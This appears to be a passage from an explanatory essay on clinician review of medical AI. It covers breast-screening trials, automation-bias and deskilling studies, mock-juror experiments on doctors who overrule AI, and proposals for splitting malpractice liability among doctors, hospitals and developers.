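A clinician and an AI can still find more together than either would alone if neither influences the other. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast screening, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high enough AI risk score sent a case to a group discussion even if the radiologists had seen nothing wrong. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) reported the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, and two radiologists plus the AI found 269. The AI alone would have found 246, and one radiologist plus the AI 261. Radiologists discussed every suspicious case before calling a woman back, even in the comparison with AI alone, so the study did not test AI without human oversight.

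### Trusting wrong advice

Reviewers correct fewer errors when they trust the AI, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced chose the correct rating in 80 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

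These results suggest that the most experienced radiologists corrected about 46 percent of wrong suggestions (*c*) and departed from about 18 percent of right ones (*w*). At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than 28 percent of cases. For the least experienced, the threshold is about 50 percent. This estimate is harsh on the radiologists, because adjacent ratings on the scale often lead to similar care and radiologists disagree about them anyway. It still suggests that review by a junior doctor is poor protection against bad AI advice.

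Training does not reliably protect doctors from wrong AI advice. In a 2025 randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received wrong advice in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent overall, compared with 85 percent for the doctors whose advice contained no errors.

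Explanations may not help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on cases of sudden breathing failure. A systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. This raises doubts about the FDA's exemption for decision support, because a clinician may be able to review the basis for the software's advice and still miss a mistake.

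One remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a version of this used in routine breast screening in Germany. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared in 3,959 screenings and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Kenya's AI Consult similarly checks what the clinician has written. This approach keeps the clinician's judgment independent, but it saves little time.

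### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

The largest randomized test of reduced review is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programs commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

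*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that with AI-supported screening, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, while the cancer detection rate rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If ordinary screening takes 200 readings per 100 women, a 44 percent reduction leaves about 112. An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants found a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

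Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, HealthDay (2026) reported. The difference, about 82 cases compared with 93, is too small to establish that AI prevents interval cancers, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

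MASAI is strong evidence for Adams's claim that less review can be safe. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial showed only that programs can do without a second reader for most women. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, drew a similarly limited conclusion in an announcement that AJMC quoted, saying the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and perhaps shorten waiting times.

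A Norwegian study shows the limits of choosing cases by risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1 percent with the older version, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 percent. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore not have had a second reader. Some were probably invisible or absent at screening, and a second radiologist would not have found those.

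### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse after relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

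The drop of 6 percentage points is large, but the study can't establish that loss of skill caused it. Researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centers were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it three months earlier. Randomized trials usually find that AI increases detection, so something besides lost skill probably contributed to the fall.

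If reviewers lose skill, the benefit of review can disappear without anyone noticing. In the favorable example, review cut errors from 50 to 39 per 1,000. If the share of errors that reviewers corrected fell from 60 to 40 percent, the total would rise to 49, only one fewer than without review.

Clinics could guard against this by having doctors regularly work without AI. They could also insert cases with known AI errors into the review queue, much as airport security inserts fake images of weapons into baggage scans. This would keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. Adding cases the AI is known to have gotten right would measure how often reviewers wrongly overrule it. Few hospitals know either rate, and without both they can't tell whether their reviewers make the AI safer.

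### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Doctors have a legal reason to agree with AI even when they doubt it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI was not mentioned, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50 percent when AI had also missed the bleed.

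*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI had found a bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The figure was 78.7 percent in a second case, about a missed lung cancer. A doctor who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong is therefore in a worse legal position than one who had no AI.

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when jurors were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Developers who publish error rates would therefore help doctors in court as well as in the clinic.

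In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. If the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7 percent sided with the patient. If the radiologist had read it once without AI and again with it, 52.9 percent did. Reading the scan first without AI is also a sensible precaution against automation bias, so radiologists have both a legal and a medical reason to do it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

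Agreement with AI also influences how people judge treatment decisions. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treatment that later harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study with 1,202 US adults and extended it to Germany. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

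| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

US participants rated a doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable when it agreed with the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave, and about 0.3 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose. Agreeing with the AI therefore mattered at least as much as following ordinary practice. German doctors, who may serve as court-appointed experts in malpractice cases, also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it.

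All these participants read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The cases also include only patients who came to harm. This matters for policy because they leave out the doctor who rightly overrules a false alarm, which spares the patient a needless test and will probably never lead to a lawsuit.

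Fear of a lawsuit could make doctors overrule AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. If they corrected half as many errors and wrongly overruled half as many correct outputs, careful reviewers would prevent about 5 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 11, while reviewers who do more harm than good would add 4 instead of 8. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which a radiologist who thinks the AI is wrong orders another scan anyway. The scan raises costs and makes the patient anxious, but the record shows no disagreement with the AI.

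### Who should be liable

Doctors and hospitals say unclear liability discourages them from using AI. According to Healthcare Innovation, the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions told HHS that in medicine the licensed clinician is responsible, but that it is unclear who is responsible when the clinician had no part in designing, validating or choosing the tool. The American Hospital Association added that developers may keep parts of an algorithm secret, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws.

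*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be held responsible for harmful errors.

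The proposal followed an AMA issue brief that divided responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organizations. Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argued doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology is outside their control. Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targeted indemnification clauses. Such a clause may require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit.

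Contracts can already leave the doctor with most of the risk. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart screening tool escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. A company may therefore want a doctor to approve its AI's decisions even if the approval makes nobody safer.

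The AMA's argument is strongest when the doctor could not have caught the error, for example because the AI's laboratory data were incomplete or out of date and the doctor had no way to check. It is weaker when the doctor didn't read a clear warning in the patient's chart, because a broad shield would reduce doctors' incentive to read such warnings.

The details of the liability shield matter because jurors already seem to favor doctors who agree with AI. A law that protected only doctors who followed the AI's advice would remove much of the remaining legal risk of following bad advice but leave the risk of overruling it. A better law would also protect doctors who overruled the AI for sound reasons recorded at the time. It could give extra weight to a judgment they recorded before seeing the AI's output.

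Moving liability to developers would give them a stronger reason to find and fix errors, which they can do for every user at once. Hospitals would still have to answer for errors caused by how they set up and use a tool.

A shield for doctors would make no difference if the AI acted without a doctor. If the blood-pressure app raised the woman's dose by itself and she fainted and broke her hip, she would probably have to seek compensation from the company. A startup might not have the money to pay her, so the AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would matter more to her than its proposed shield.
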